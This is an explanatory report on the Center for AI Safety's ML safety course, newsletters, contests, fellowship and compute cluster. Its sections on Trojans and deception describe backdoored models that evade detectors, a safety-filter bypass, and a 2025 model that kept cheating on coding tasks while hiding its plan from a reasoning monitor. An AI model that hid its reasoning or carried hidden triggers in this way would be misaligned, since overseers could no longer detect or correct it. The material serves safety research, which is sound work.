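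| Monitoring | Anomalies; calibration; transparency; Trojans; emergent behaviour | Detect anomalies; detect Trojans |
| Alignment | Honesty; machine ethics | Use transparency tools to find inconsistencies in language models trained on ethics |
| Systemic safety | Forecasting; cyberdefence; cooperation between AI systems | None |
| Existential risk | Arguments for the risk; possible catastrophes; capabilities externalities | None |

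The hazard analysis part came from safety engineering and contained little machine learning. In the lecture on Black Swans, Hendrycks discussed why some quantities have extreme values. One reason is that their causes multiply instead of adding up. As an invented example, suppose an accident starts with 1 unit of damage, and ten factors are each equally likely to double or halve it. The typical result is still 1 unit, because the doublings and halvings cancel out. But each factor multiplies the damage by 1.25 on average, so the average result is 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.3 units. The worst 17% of accidents cause 88% of the damage. Someone who had seen only a handful of accidents could easily greatly underestimate the risk.

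### A bow tie for an AI agent

Hendrycks also taught several models of how accidents happen. One is the bow-tie diagram, which engineers draw around an event they want to avoid. They put the event at the knot, the threats that might cause it on the left and its possible consequences on the right. Then they add barriers on the left to make the event less likely and on the right to make it less harmful.

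Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its invoices, and the event at the knot is a payment to a fraudster. The company receives ten forged invoices a month, each for $50,000. On the left, it adds an anomaly detector that catches nine of them before the agent pays. On the right, it limits the agent's first payment to any new supplier to $5,000 and has someone check the supplier before paying the rest.

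| Barriers | Fraudulent payments a month | Loss from each | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Detector | 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Detector and payment limit | 1 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Neither barrier is very good, but together they reduce the loss a hundredfold.

The oil and gas engineer who reviewed the course knew these diagrams from work and disagreed with how Hendrycks had drawn his. The engineer wrote the review about a month after the course came out, while taking part in Refine, a programme for people trying out new approaches to alignment. *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* objects that Hendrycks put monitoring on the right, among the recovery measures. An alarm that detects a wet floor belongs on the left, because it warns people to walk around the water but does nothing for someone who has already fallen.

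Woodside replied that an anomaly detector could also recognise a situation too dangerous for an AI system and stop people from using the system there. That is also prevention, so Woodside conceded most of the engineer's point. But which side a detector belongs on also depends on the event at the knot. In the invoice example, a detector that screens invoices before payment is on the left, while one that notices a strange payment an hour later, in time for the bank to freeze it, is on the right. The engineer added that for an existential catastrophe every barrier would have to be on the left, because nobody could recover.

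A bow tie also makes barriers look more independent than they are. For example, a manager in a hurry might both switch off the detector and raise the payment limit. Hendrycks therefore also taught STAMP, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, which treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people in it. *Summary of ML Safety Course* (2022), the engineer's notes on the lectures, explains that the simpler models assume causes lead to effects in a straight line, which often isn't true in complex systems. The engineer found this insightful but didn't notice Hendrycks using STAMP anywhere else in the course.

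### Attacks, anomalies and hidden triggers

In the robustness part, students learned how an attacker finds the small change δ that makes an image classifier fail. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. The attacker leaves the network alone and adjusts the image to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

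δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

For each pixel, ∇ₓL gives the direction and rate at which the loss L changes as the pixel gets brighter. The attacker uses only the direction and shifts every pixel by the full allowance ε.

A simple classifier shows why such small shifts can be enough. Suppose it multiplies each of 100,000 pixel values by a weight, adds up the results and labels the picture a cat if the total is positive. The weights average 0.001 in size. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, shifting every pixel by 0.03 in whichever direction lowers the total reduces it by 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.03 = 3. A picture that scored 1.5 would then score −1.5 and no longer be labeled a cat.

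Projected gradient descent is a stronger attack that takes many smaller steps and trims the result back whenever it exceeds the limit. Developers use attacks like these for adversarial training. Students also learned about certified robustness, a proof that no change within a certain range can alter the model's answer. TW123 and colleagues suggested that this research might one day guarantee that a model would not turn against people in certain situations. Such a guarantee would go far beyond proofs about slightly altered photographs.

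One basic method of anomaly detection uses the classifier's confidence. If the highest probability it gives to any label is low, the input may be unlike its training data. Outlier exposure improves on this by training the model to treat unrelated images as anomalies. The engineer doubted that this would help with more general systems, since developers might not know in advance what counts as unusual. Woodside answered that a model trained on one set of outliers can also detect others.

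Hendrycks taught saliency maps, which colour the parts of a picture that most affected a classifier's answer, but warned that many transparency tools produce pictures that are fun to look at and explain little. Students learned to look for a Trojan by searching for a trigger, such as a small patch, that makes the model give one particular answer whatever else is in the picture. This works only if the defender knows roughly what form the attack takes.

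The engineer was puzzled by the material on detecting proxy gaming, because a system that games its goal is doing exactly what its programmers told it to do. A detector would seem to measure only how badly they had specified the goal. Woodside replied that developers might have one measure that is good but expensive, such as asking a large group of people, and a cheap model that imitates it. A detector that could tell when the model no longer matched that measure, without asking the people again, would be very useful.

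### Honesty and ethics

Hendrycks taught that honesty and truthfulness are separate properties, as he had in the agenda. One of his examples was the benchmark TruthfulQA. Larger models then tended to be less truthful on it, partly because they had learned more of the falsehoods that people repeat. By CAIS's 2024 study of safetywashing, the trend had reversed.

In another example, researchers put language models in a setting that encouraged them to lie and found signs that the models still represented the truth internally. The engineer couldn't work out how the experiment had produced the lies. Woodside explained that the paper was under review and not yet public, so students had to take the result on trust.

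Hendrycks taught machine ethics with Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games in which an agent can earn points by behaving badly. Agents that researchers had given an artificial conscience behaved better without scoring lower. (In the later MACHIAVELLI benchmark, more restrained agents generally scored lower.) He also described a moral parliament, in which imaginary delegates for different ethical theories bargain over what an AI system should do. The engineer thought the experiments were just complicated pattern recognition on labelled examples, and wanted to know what followed from them.

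The lecture on power-averseness was missing when the course came out, because there was so little experimental research to teach. Hendrycks planned to release it that autumn but had still not posted a recording when applications for the spring 2023 run opened.

In the systemic safety part, Hendrycks covered forecasting, cyberdefence and cooperation. The material on cooperation included some game theory and a warning that research on cooperation might also help AI systems collude against people.

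### Why existential risk came last

TW123 and colleagues wrote that existential risk came last because a course on a research topic typically ends with the broader importance of what students have learned. Their worry about researchers who weren't already open to existential risk was probably at least as important. A student could get through six parts and learn useful methods before having to decide what to make of the argument about extinction. The agenda had used the same strategy, but the course was more candid. Hendrycks mentioned possible existential hazards in the opening lecture, and the course openly included a whole part on them.

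A commenter on the engineer's review wanted more examples of possible failures near the start of the course, but saw good reason not to emphasize too heavily how each research area related to existential risk. The course had two audiences, people already worried about existential risk and people who cared only about the technical content. Stressing the risk might make the second group think they had to accept the arguments before they could work on the problems. They might also recommend the course to fewer colleagues, so fewer people would see the material on existential risk.

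In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, the engineer said they had hoped for a thorough account of how present-day systems might lead to a catastrophe, but found some brief arguments and famous people's opinions about AI risk. In the comments, the engineer suggested that it might be better to drop the material than to "mostly show quotes by famous people" without engaging with the arguments.

Woodside replied that this part was unfinished and should be complete by the end of the autumn, and the commenter understood that Hendrycks would soon add more arguments. This was fair, since both the course and the review were new. But quotations were a poor placeholder. Stephen Hawking's concern about existential risk may reassure someone who already shares it, but a sceptical ML researcher wants to know whether he was right, and TW123 and colleagues had designed the course with sceptics in mind.

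Hendrycks added one substantial argument to the course, in a lecture on his March 2023 paper "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans". The lecture replaced a planned one on how people and AI systems might evolve together. In the final assignment, he encouraged students to evaluate the arguments about AI safety for themselves.

### The summer of 2022

The students of ML Safety Scholars were the first to take the course, and were working through it before it was public. Most of them first spent two weeks on basic machine learning, using MIT's open course, and three weeks on deep learning, using mainly University of Michigan material. They then spent three weeks on ML safety and did a final project.

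TW123 and colleagues planned a nine-week programme at 30 to 40 hours a week, but it ran for ten weeks. Students who finished received $4,500, or $4,000 if they skipped the project. In the retrospective, Woodside reported more than 450 applications and just over 100 admissions. Sixty-three students graduated and 41 dropped out.

Thirteen of those who left gave personal, family or health reasons, and 12 wanted to spend their time on something else. Eight found the work harder or longer than they had expected. All applicants had ticked a box to confirm that they were free for 30 to 40 hours a week, but many told Woodside they had assumed the hours were exaggerated. Among the graduates, 47% said they had spent more than 30 hours a week on the course.

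Women were much more likely than men to drop out. Woodside estimated that their odds were 5.5 times as high, with an 80% confidence interval from 2.6 to 12. The usual 95% interval would run from about 1.7 to 18, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, but chance alone probably doesn't explain it. Women more often gave personal or family reasons for leaving. Woodside regretted not following up sooner with students who fell behind.

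He also suspected 19 students of plagiarism, which surprised him. The stipend was part of the cause, and at least two people seemed to have enrolled intending to copy everything, but he thought his own rules had also contributed. He had been slow to grant extensions and had no detailed plagiarism policy at the start, so a struggling student with a deadline that night could ask for an exception, drop out or cheat. He recommended giving everyone a few late days to use for any reason.

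The stipend also had the effect Woodside wanted. Most graduates said they couldn't or wouldn't have taken part without it, and only five said it was their main motive.

The graduates were enthusiastic in an anonymous survey. Of the 63, 44 said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said the opposite. Every graduate answered because they had to complete the survey to be paid, but none of the 41 students who dropped out did. If none of the dropouts had become more concerned, the share would fall from 70% of graduates to about 42% of everyone who started. That would still be a large effect for one summer, although the survey measured opinions, not what the students went on to do. Woodside wished he had assigned more counterarguments, such as those of Katja Grace, a researcher who had recently published a critique of the case for AI risk.

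Students often liked the plainest work best. Partway through the programme, at Hendrycks's suggestion, they began to read published papers, summarising each one and naming a real strength and a real weakness. One student described this as role-playing a researcher. The discussion groups went badly because there were too few teaching assistants to lead them and some students kept their cameras and microphones off.

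Deep learning was so difficult that students spent only about two of the planned three weeks on ML safety. Woodside recommended cutting the introductory machine learning to leave more time for the other two subjects.

### A shorter course

CAIS went further and dropped both introductory subjects when it ran Introduction to ML Safety that autumn. The course lasted eight weeks, from 26 September to 18 November. Students needed some background in deep learning and committed at least five hours a week to lectures, reading, assignments and a one-hour discussion. This time paid facilitators led the discussions. One track was for newcomers and another was for people who already knew the arguments about existential risk. Students who finished received $1,000 if they could legally work in the United States.

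The next run of the course lasted from 20 February to 21 April 2023. The summer programme had paid full-time students $500 a week. CAIS lowered the stipend to $500 in total for this run, according to *Skill up in ML for AI safety with the Intro to ML Safety course* (2023).

In the comments on that announcement, someone who had helped design the course compared it with its main alternatives. AGI Safety Fundamentals gave people a broad view of conceptual research, and MLAB, an engineering bootcamp, taught them to build models with PyTorch, a standard programming library. The commenter considered Introduction to ML Safety best for learning about current research and how to read papers. They hadn't taken MLAB, but thought the three overlapped very little.

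*Intro to ML Safety virtual program* (2023) announced another eight-week CAIS course for that summer, from 12 June to 14 August. CAIS did not repeat ML Safety Scholars. It had judged the shorter course likely to be better value for money, according to *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023).

The change made the course cheaper and brought it closer to its original audience, people who already knew machine learning. But it no longer served undergraduates who didn't, as ML Safety Scholars had. When one of them asked in May 2023 for something equivalent, Woodside could only suggest taking an online machine learning course on their own and then applying for the short course.

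### The 2024 textbook

In 2024 CAIS launched a textbook and a new online course for a different audience. Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024) requires no technical background. It keeps much of the earlier course's material on robustness, monitoring and safety engineering, but adds long chapters on ethics, game theory and governance. The launch announcement, Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), described making AI safe as a challenge for society as a whole and "more than just a machine learning problem".

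Hendrycks also reversed the order in his book, whose first chapter is an overview of catastrophic risks, including malicious use, competition between developers, accidents inside organisations and AI systems that escape control. By then CAIS, which he directed, had published its statement on extinction, so the subject would hardly have surprised readers.

The textbook still includes the bow tie diagram, in a form closer to what the engineer wanted, which was to define risk simply as the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. *Component Failure Accident Models and Methods*, the section that covers the diagram, uses a two-factor equation of this kind. Barriers on the left of the diagram reduce probability, and barriers on the right reduce severity.

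The first online course based on the book ran from July to October 2024. Participants met in small groups for nine weeks, at about five hours a week, then spent four weeks on a project of their own. The course was free, but CAIS no longer advertised a stipend. In July 2026 the website for *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* still had a link for joining the course.

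## How did it use newsletters, competitions and workshops?

Few working researchers would sign up for a course that takes weeks, so Hendrycks and CAIS also tried to reach them through things they already did, such as skimming summaries of new papers, competing on leaderboards and submitting work to conferences.

### A newsletter for people who read papers

Hendrycks started the ML Safety Newsletter in the autumn of 2021, soon after he released the agenda. In the first issue, *MLSN #1: ICLR Safety Paper Roundup*, he wrote that it would cover experimental research and be "palatable to the broader machine learning research community". He described it as his own project, but by *MLSN #8* CAIS was describing it as the center's. He had planned to publish monthly, but issues came out about every two months, with the ninth around April 2023.

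He organised the newsletter by the agenda's four areas, so someone who worked on robustness could read only that part. Under each heading he usually described one paper at some length, with a picture and a few sentences on why it mattered, then listed others in one line each.

The sixth issue of the ML Safety Newsletter, from autumn 2022, led its robustness coverage with a paper by Carlini and colleagues that improved a method of certified robustness for image classifiers. The method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, cleans each copy with an image-generating model, and takes the label that the classifier gives most often. The researchers used better existing models for the cleaning and classifying, which raised the proven accuracy on ImageNet by 14 percentage points. The newsletter included the paper because ordinary tests can miss important faults that a proof would rule out.

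For monitoring, the newsletter featured a survey of transparency methods, partly because such methods might one day reveal when a language model says something it represents as false. For systemic safety, it featured Autocast, a forecasting benchmark by Hendrycks's own group, and mentioned a $625,000 contest based on it.

The alignment paper drew the most debate. It was about goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns the wrong goal even though its designers specified the right one. The paper presented this as more worrying than an agent that simply breaks down, since a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more harm. The newsletter questioned whether the two could be kept apart. It argued that future robots will have routines for getting up after a fall and carrying on, so a simple perceptual mistake about the goal could lead a robot to persistently pursue the wrong thing. If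 so, researchers trying to fix goal misgeneralisation might end up improving general capabilities. A reader suggested asking whether the model "knew" that its designers would object to what it was doing, but admitted that this mostly didn't work yet.

Like the course, the newsletter left extinction until near the end. Under "Other News", it reported two surveys of ML researchers' views and let readers draw their own conclusions. In one, 36% of language processing researchers at least weakly agreed that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. In the other, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Their answers varied widely, with 48% putting the chance at 10% or more and 25% putting it at zero.

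### A second newsletter for everyone else

CAIS began the AI Safety Newsletter in April 2023. In *MLSN #9*, the center described it to its technical readers as more frequent, written for a broader audience and not limited to papers. The second issue covered natural selection, press coverage of AI safety, and ChaosGPT, a chatbot-based agent that someone had told to destroy humanity. The third covered policy proposals. CAIS had published five issues by 9 May, while the older newsletter took about a year to reach its sixth.

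At the end of 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) counted more than 7,500 subscribers to the two newsletters combined. That was seven months after the statement on extinction had made CAIS famous, so the figure doesn't show how many people were reading either newsletter before then. It also doesn't show how many subscribers were ML researchers rather than members of the general public, which we would need to know to judge the original strategy.

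### The NeurIPS workshop

The fifth issue of the ML Safety Newsletter was entirely about prizes. Besides the forecasting contest, they included $100,000 for systems that can tell when a moral question is ambiguous, $50,000 for finding Trojans and $100,000 for papers at a workshop. The issue also listed contests funded by others. CAIS also supported three awards at ECCV, a computer vision conference, for work on attacks that people can see or that defenders haven't anticipated, both of which the agenda had described as neglected by researchers.

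Academic workshops are small events attached to large conferences, where researchers present papers that the organisers have accepted. In *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, the organisers said that, to their knowledge, their workshop was the first at a top ML conference to discuss existential risk explicitly.

The organizers split the prize money in half. The best papers would share $50,000, regardless of the researchers' views on existential risk. The other $50,000 was for researchers who explained how their work related to existential risk and engaged with existing arguments about it. This gave people a reason to write something like the x-risk sheet that Hendrycks and Mazeika had published in June, though they could write a decent analysis for the money without believing it. The competition was much more explicit about existential risk than the 2021 agenda, which had only hinted at it.

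NeurIPS scheduled its virtual workshops for 9 December 2022, and an outside newsletter, *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety*, summarised some of the papers just before the workshop began. One team had got around an image generator's safety filter, which blocked only 17 concepts. Another found that listening to a debate did not help people answer questions better, which was evidence against a popular idea for supervising AI. A third showed that someone could alter a network so that a standard tool for inspecting it gave misleading results. The newsletter also summarised papers on more conventional topics, such as unusual inputs and adversarial attacks.

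CAIS does not seem to have published submission or attendance figures for the workshop. A cost model built for CAIS the following year put the budget at $110,000 and the cost at about $200 per participant, which implies roughly 550 participants, including those who attended without submitting papers. That number is a model assumption, not a head count. In *AISN #45* (2024), CAIS reported 51 submissions and 34 accepted papers for a later NeurIPS workshop, on AI agents.

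### The Trojan Detection Challenge

Hendrycks and Woodside had described machine learning as a field that relies on shared scores. A contest suits such a field because it provides a score, along with a deadline and prize money. The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge also offered professional credit by inviting first-placed teams to co-write the paper on the results and give a talk at NeurIPS.

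The competition tested how hard it is to find Trojans, which are behaviours that someone has deliberately hidden in a neural network. Existing detectors did well against ordinary Trojans, but there were signs that a careful attacker could defeat them. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes how the organisers made detection harder. They started with clean networks and trained the Trojans in, while penalising any change that made a network look different from a clean one. They also trained each network to ignore near-matches to its real triggers.

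They produced about 8,000 networks this way, all image classifiers for handwritten digits, small photographs or traffic signs. The trigger was a patch in one part of the picture for some networks and a faint pattern across the whole picture for others. A detector had to take an entire network as input and classify it as safe or unsafe.

The contest had four tracks and a final round:

- **Detection.** Entrants received labelled examples of clean and Trojaned networks, then had to sort new ones.
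- **Target label prediction.** Given a Trojaned network, they had to work out which answer the trigger produced.
- **Trigger synthesis.** They had to find where the trigger patch was and what shape it had.
- **Evasive Trojans.** They switched sides and built 200 Trojaned networks that existing detectors would miss. Each Trojan had to work more than 97% of the time.
- **Final round.** Entrants tried to detect Trojans made with a method from the evasive track.

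The organisers scored detection by AUROC, on which guessing earns 50% and perfect detection 100%. In the evasive track they took the highest AUROC that any of three existing detectors achieved, and the lowest number won. For trigger synthesis they used

IoU = area covered by both the guess and the real patch ÷ area covered by either

Small errors lower the IoU sharply. If the patch is 6 pixels square and the guess is the right size but 3 pixels too far left, the two squares share 18 pixels and together cover 54, so the IoU is 33%.

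Entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) could start on 19 July and make up to five submissions a day on practice networks. By early November, 193 teams had joined, and 70 of them had made a total of 1,210 submissions.

| Track | Measure | Best earlier method | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | AUROC | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Target label prediction | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Trigger synthesis | IoU | 6.6% | 28.4% |
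| Evasive Trojans | Detectors' AUROC (lower is better) | 73.9% | 49.3% |
| Final round | AUROC | 60.3% | 100% |

The organisers made a mistake in scoring the evasive track by rewarding entrants for pushing the AUROC of two detectors below 50%. Entrants should have aimed for 50%, which is equivalent to chance, because a defender can reverse the verdicts of a detector that scores 30% and get 70%. Mazeika and colleagues found that the winning entries still beat the earlier methods after allowing for this. The winning entries also reduced the third detector to chance, even though it trained on the Trojans it was supposed to catch.

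In the final round, however, the detectors won decisively. The round used Trojans from the runner-up in the evasive track, which had fooled all the existing detectors, and two teams caught them perfectly with new ones. Exness, the team that won the detection track, had simply calculated a few summary statistics for the numbers in each layer of a network and fed them into a basic statistical model. Evidently it was hard to insert a Trojan without leaving traces throughout the network.

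That is good news for defenders, but the contest made their job easier than usual. Teams could learn from many labelled networks produced by the same kinds of attack. A company that downloads a model from a stranger has no such collection, and nobody had one for AI systems that were secretly planning harm.

### Do Trojans resemble a deceptive AI?

Larsen and Woodside argued about this in 2022 while the contest was running. Larsen granted that Trojans were roughly similar to deception and that a very good Trojan detector might plausibly find a deceptive system, but he doubted whether finding one would help much. His case was partly an argument he attributed to John Wentworth, who researches alignment theory.

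If a detector flags a model as deceptive, developers can train the model until the detector stops flagging it, or discard it and start again. Both approaches select for models that pass the detector, and some of those will be deceptive in ways it can't detect. Larsen also feared that a clever enough model would try to evade the detector. Nobody knew how strongly training favoured deception, and he wanted researchers to understand what makes training produce deceptive models so they could avoid it.

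Woodside answered that the problem affects every imperfect detector, and he doubted that anyone could build a perfect one. He suggested keeping some detectors out of training and using them only at the end. If one went off, developers would have to rethink their approach. He thought a person looking for a new design was much less likely to find a way past these detectors by accident than an automatic training process that adjusts a model millions of times.

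It's a sensible precaution, but how much it helps depends on Larsen's unknown quantity. Let *p* be the share of trained models that are deceptive, and *m* the share of those that the held-back detector misses. If it never raises a false alarm, then among the models it passes

share that are deceptive = *pm* ÷ (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

If a detector misses one deceptive model in ten and half of all trained models are deceptive, about 9% of the models that pass will be deceptive. That rises to 47%, or nearly half, if 90% of trained models are deceptive. These figures assume that starting again doesn't make the remaining deceptive models harder to spot.

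Woodside also conceded that he doubted Trojans, the subject of the contest, were yet a good simplified version of deception, because a computer could find the triggers of 2022 by brute force. He thought longer and more complicated triggers, in systems that make a series of decisions, would be a better test, and he saw the existing research as groundwork for that. Trojans did have one clear advantage under CAIS's rule about side effects. Hendrycks, commenting as Dan H, didn't see how defending against them would make a model better at coding or give it new general skills.

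The November results showed that entrants who knew which detectors they faced had made them perform no better than chance, as Larsen would have predicted. New detectors then caught the same kind of Trojan, as Woodside would have hoped, though with the help of labelled examples.

CAIS helped run another Trojan contest in 2023, this time with language models, and more than 125 teams took part. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes it from a winning team's point of view. Entrants received a model with many planted triggers and had to recover them. They could find plenty of text that made the model produce the planted outputs, but it was seldom the text the organisers had used. Woodside had correctly predicted that longer triggers would make the problem harder.

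Larsen's main worry also looks better founded than it did in 2022. In January 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. When the researchers trained the models against examples that provoked the bad behaviour, the models mostly learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely, and so hid the behaviour better. In 2025 OpenAI got a similar result with a model that cheated on programming tasks. Researchers penalised the model whenever a monitor detected a plan to cheat in its written reasoning. After enough of these penalties, the model still cheated but no longer wrote down the plan.

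Some evidence also supports Woodside. A few months after the first of those experiments, Anthropic reported that a very simple detector could use the models' internal activity to predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. Nobody had trained the models to evade it. The researchers cautioned that deliberately planted behaviour may be easier to detect than deception that arises naturally, a doubt raised earlier about Trojans.

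A more recent contest gave the defenders less information. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), one team prepared two similar models and hid harmful behaviour in one of them. The other team had to identify that model while knowing little or nothing about the behaviour. Defenders could do this reliably for image classifiers when they had some hints. For language models, they generally needed a hint to make any progress.

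A detector is much more useful if developers don't train against it. It is still unclear how well success at detecting planted behaviour carries over to behaviour that nobody planted.

### SafeBench

The argument over Trojans was about whether someone had chosen a good benchmark, and CAIS's next contest asked other people to propose better ones. The contest, *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas*, began in October 2022 and offered $50,000 for a good idea and $100,000 for an outstanding one. CAIS promised to award at least $100,000 in total, and perhaps as much as $500,000. Entrants had until August 2023 and needed to submit only a short written proposal.

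The judges were Hendrycks, Christiano and Burns. The following January, Hendrycks and Christiano disagreed about which research counted as safety.

One reader liked the size of the prizes. Effective altruists had offered smaller prizes before without attracting much work from outsiders, but these were large enough to make a stranger take the project seriously.

*What's Happening in AI Evaluation (Before the End of the Year)* (Schellaert, 2022) listed SafeBench on 3 November as a new competition with up to $500,000 for ML safety benchmark ideas. The Future Fund's regranting programme was paying for the contest, but FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founders financed the fund, collapsed that month. When someone later noticed that the website was down, Zhang, posting as Oliver Z, confirmed that the competition had lost its funding because of the collapse. He didn't use the name SafeBench,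 but this was the same contest.

It isn't clear when CAIS cancelled the contest. An outside newsletter, *Robustness and Evolution*, still described it as under way in January 2023, so some people may have worked on proposals that nobody was going to judge. On 31 December 2022, hrosspet (2022), in *Source of funding*, asked whether the forecasting contest's prize money came from FTX, since that would affect the risk of winning it.

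CAIS relaunched SafeBench on 25 March 2024 with money from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. *USD250K in Prizes SafeBench Competition Announcement* called for benchmarks that test AI safety empirically. CAIS halved the maximum prize pool to $250,000, offering three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. The deadline was 25 February 2025, and 120 researchers had registered by the end of 2024.

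### A dozen philosophers

Benchmarks were no use for problems that nobody could yet state clearly, such as value clarification. In *About Us*, on the fellowship's website, the center called the field's concepts "nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined" and argued that philosophers were well suited to clarifying them. It said Nick Bostrom, Peter Railton and David Chalmers had already helped to develop the subject.

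*Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) invited doctoral students and people with recent doctorates to work on philosophical problems in AI safety from January to August 2023. The fellowship would pay each fellow $60,000, cover student fees and help with housing. Fellows would also hear from leading philosophers and AI safety researchers. Readers asked about talented people with less formal training, and one suggested that fellows study how philosophy makes progress, since an AI system might someday have to do philosophy.

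The twelve philosophers who took part in the fellowship were more senior than the announcement suggested. According to *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, a collection of drafts that the fellows published for criticism, the programme also supported professors.

One of them, J. Dmitri Gallow, examined the claim that agents with almost any goal will want to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom had used it to argue that a superintelligent machine would probably be disastrous by default. Gallow used decision theory to work out how agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to act. He found that they would tend to keep their existing desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open for later. He didn't find the other tendencies Bostrom had predicted, and concluded that the argument gave at best weak support for expecting a catastrophe. CAIS had asked for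 this sort of criticism and was paying for Gallow's work, although it weakened one of the best-known arguments on CAIS's own side.

By the end of 2023 the fellows had written 21 papers, on subjects including power-seeking and whether AI agents could have moral status. They had also started three workshops at philosophy conferences, two books and a special issue of a journal, which attracted more than 30 submissions. These are the center's own figures, and they don't show whether anyone turned the ideas into experiments, the connection Woodside had wanted CAIS to make.

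CAIS now lists the fellowship among its past projects. *CAIS Field Building*, its current list of programmes, includes a three-month AI Fellowship on how advanced AI will affect society and what institutions and policies might help.

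## What did the compute cluster give academic researchers?

In February 2023, CAIS began giving safety researchers free time on a cluster of 256 high-end processors. Many of the problems CAIS cared about appear only in large models, which few universities could afford to run.

### Four chips each

Neural networks mostly run on graphics processors, or GPUs, which do many simple calculations at once. By 2022, teams made up only of industry researchers were training about 81% of large-scale models, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024). One of the main reasons was that universities lacked the money to buy or rent GPUs.

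*$100K or 100 Days* (2024) asked academics what computing hardware they could use for a single project. The typical answer was four GPUs for a few days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more in the cloud. Some complained of long queues and slow connections between machines. The survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and university Slack channels, so frustrated people may have been more likely to answer it. But *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) also found uneven access. Among the language-processing researchers it surveyed, some of them at large companies, 87.8% had access to just 9.7% of the GPUs.

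Plenty of safety research needs only one chip. A doctoral student can study the calibration of a small image classifier on a desktop computer. The student could also query a company's large language model over the internet, but couldn't inspect the model's internal activity or retrain it freely that way. Inspecting and retraining a model this way require a copy of it and hardware with enough memory to hold it.

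### From a comment to a cluster

In August 2022, while correcting Larsen and Lifland's description of CAIS, Woodside mentioned a plan to give academic safety researchers computing power and engineering help. He told them they could not have known about it, because CAIS had never mentioned it publicly. Many of these researchers had no money for computing, he wrote, and those who did often lacked the support to use it. A central service could also negotiate one big contract and maintain one system for everybody. He said the plans were in their early stages.

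CAIS opened the cluster about six months later, in February 2023 (Center for AI Safety, 2023). A paper from that April acknowledges support from the cluster, which is consistent with that date.

CAIS rented the machines from Oracle. Steven Basart of CAIS says in *Accelerating AI Safety Research at Lower Cost in the Cloud* (2024) that pooling resources made more sense than having each researcher spend millions on equipment. The case study is by WEKA, which sold CAIS its storage software.

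The Center for AI Safety's application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, lists 256 Nvidia A100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each and a network that carries 1,600 gigabits a second between machines. The A100 was Nvidia's best chip for training AI until the H100 began to replace it in late 2022. Anyone could apply, but capacity was limited and CAIS intended the form mainly for professors.

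The cluster was for research on the safety of machine learning systems. The Center for AI Safety referred applicants to "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" and the ML safety course for examples of suitable topics. It would consider other subjects if applicants could justify their effect on ML safety, so a project that aimed only to build a better model did not qualify. A dedicated team helped users, and scheduling software assigned chips to their jobs.

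### What 256 chips could do

An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data or for other chips. If it achieves 40% of the maximum, then

time in seconds = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × 312 × 10¹² × 0.4)

Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released a month after the cluster opened, are around 2 × 10²⁵.

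Most academics wanted to do something much smaller, such as fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on new examples. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a word or piece of a word). Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters on a billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 7 billion × 1 billion, or 4.2 × 10¹⁹, operations.

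| Job | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Train GPT-4 (estimate) | 256 | 20 years |
| Train GPT-3 | 256 | 114 days |
| Fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model | 8 | 12 hours |
| The same fine-tuning job | 4 | 23 hours |

Training even a 2020 model from scratch would have taken up the whole CAIS cluster for almost four months, shutting out all other users. But a researcher could start a fine-tuning job in the evening and have the result by morning.

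A typical academic with four chips could have done the same job in a day, as the last row seems to suggest, only if the chips had enough memory. Standard fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer stores each parameter along with several numbers used to update it. For 7 billion parameters, that comes to 112 gigabytes. Four desktop cards with 24 gigabytes each have only 96 gigabytes in total, whereas two A100s have 160.

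Meta released its LLaMA language models to researchers in the same month that CAIS opened the cluster. The largest had 65 billion parameters, and fine-tuning it in the standard way would take 1,040 gigabytes of memory, or at least thirteen A100s. Oracle put eight in a machine, so the job would need two machines, which would have to exchange about 130 gigabytes of corrections to the model after every step of training. The cluster's network could in principle carry them in under a second, while an ordinary 10-gigabit connection would take nearly two minutes for each of the thousands of exchanges.

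(The advantage soon shrank. In May 2023 researchers introduced QLoRA, which compresses a model and trains only a small set of added parameters. It could fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on one 48-gigabyte chip.)

### Users and papers

By November 2023, CAIS had given about 200 users access to the cluster, and they were working on 63 projects and had produced 32 papers. At the end of 2024, the Center for AI Safety (2024) counted around 350 researchers and 109 papers, which had been cited more than 4,000 times in total.

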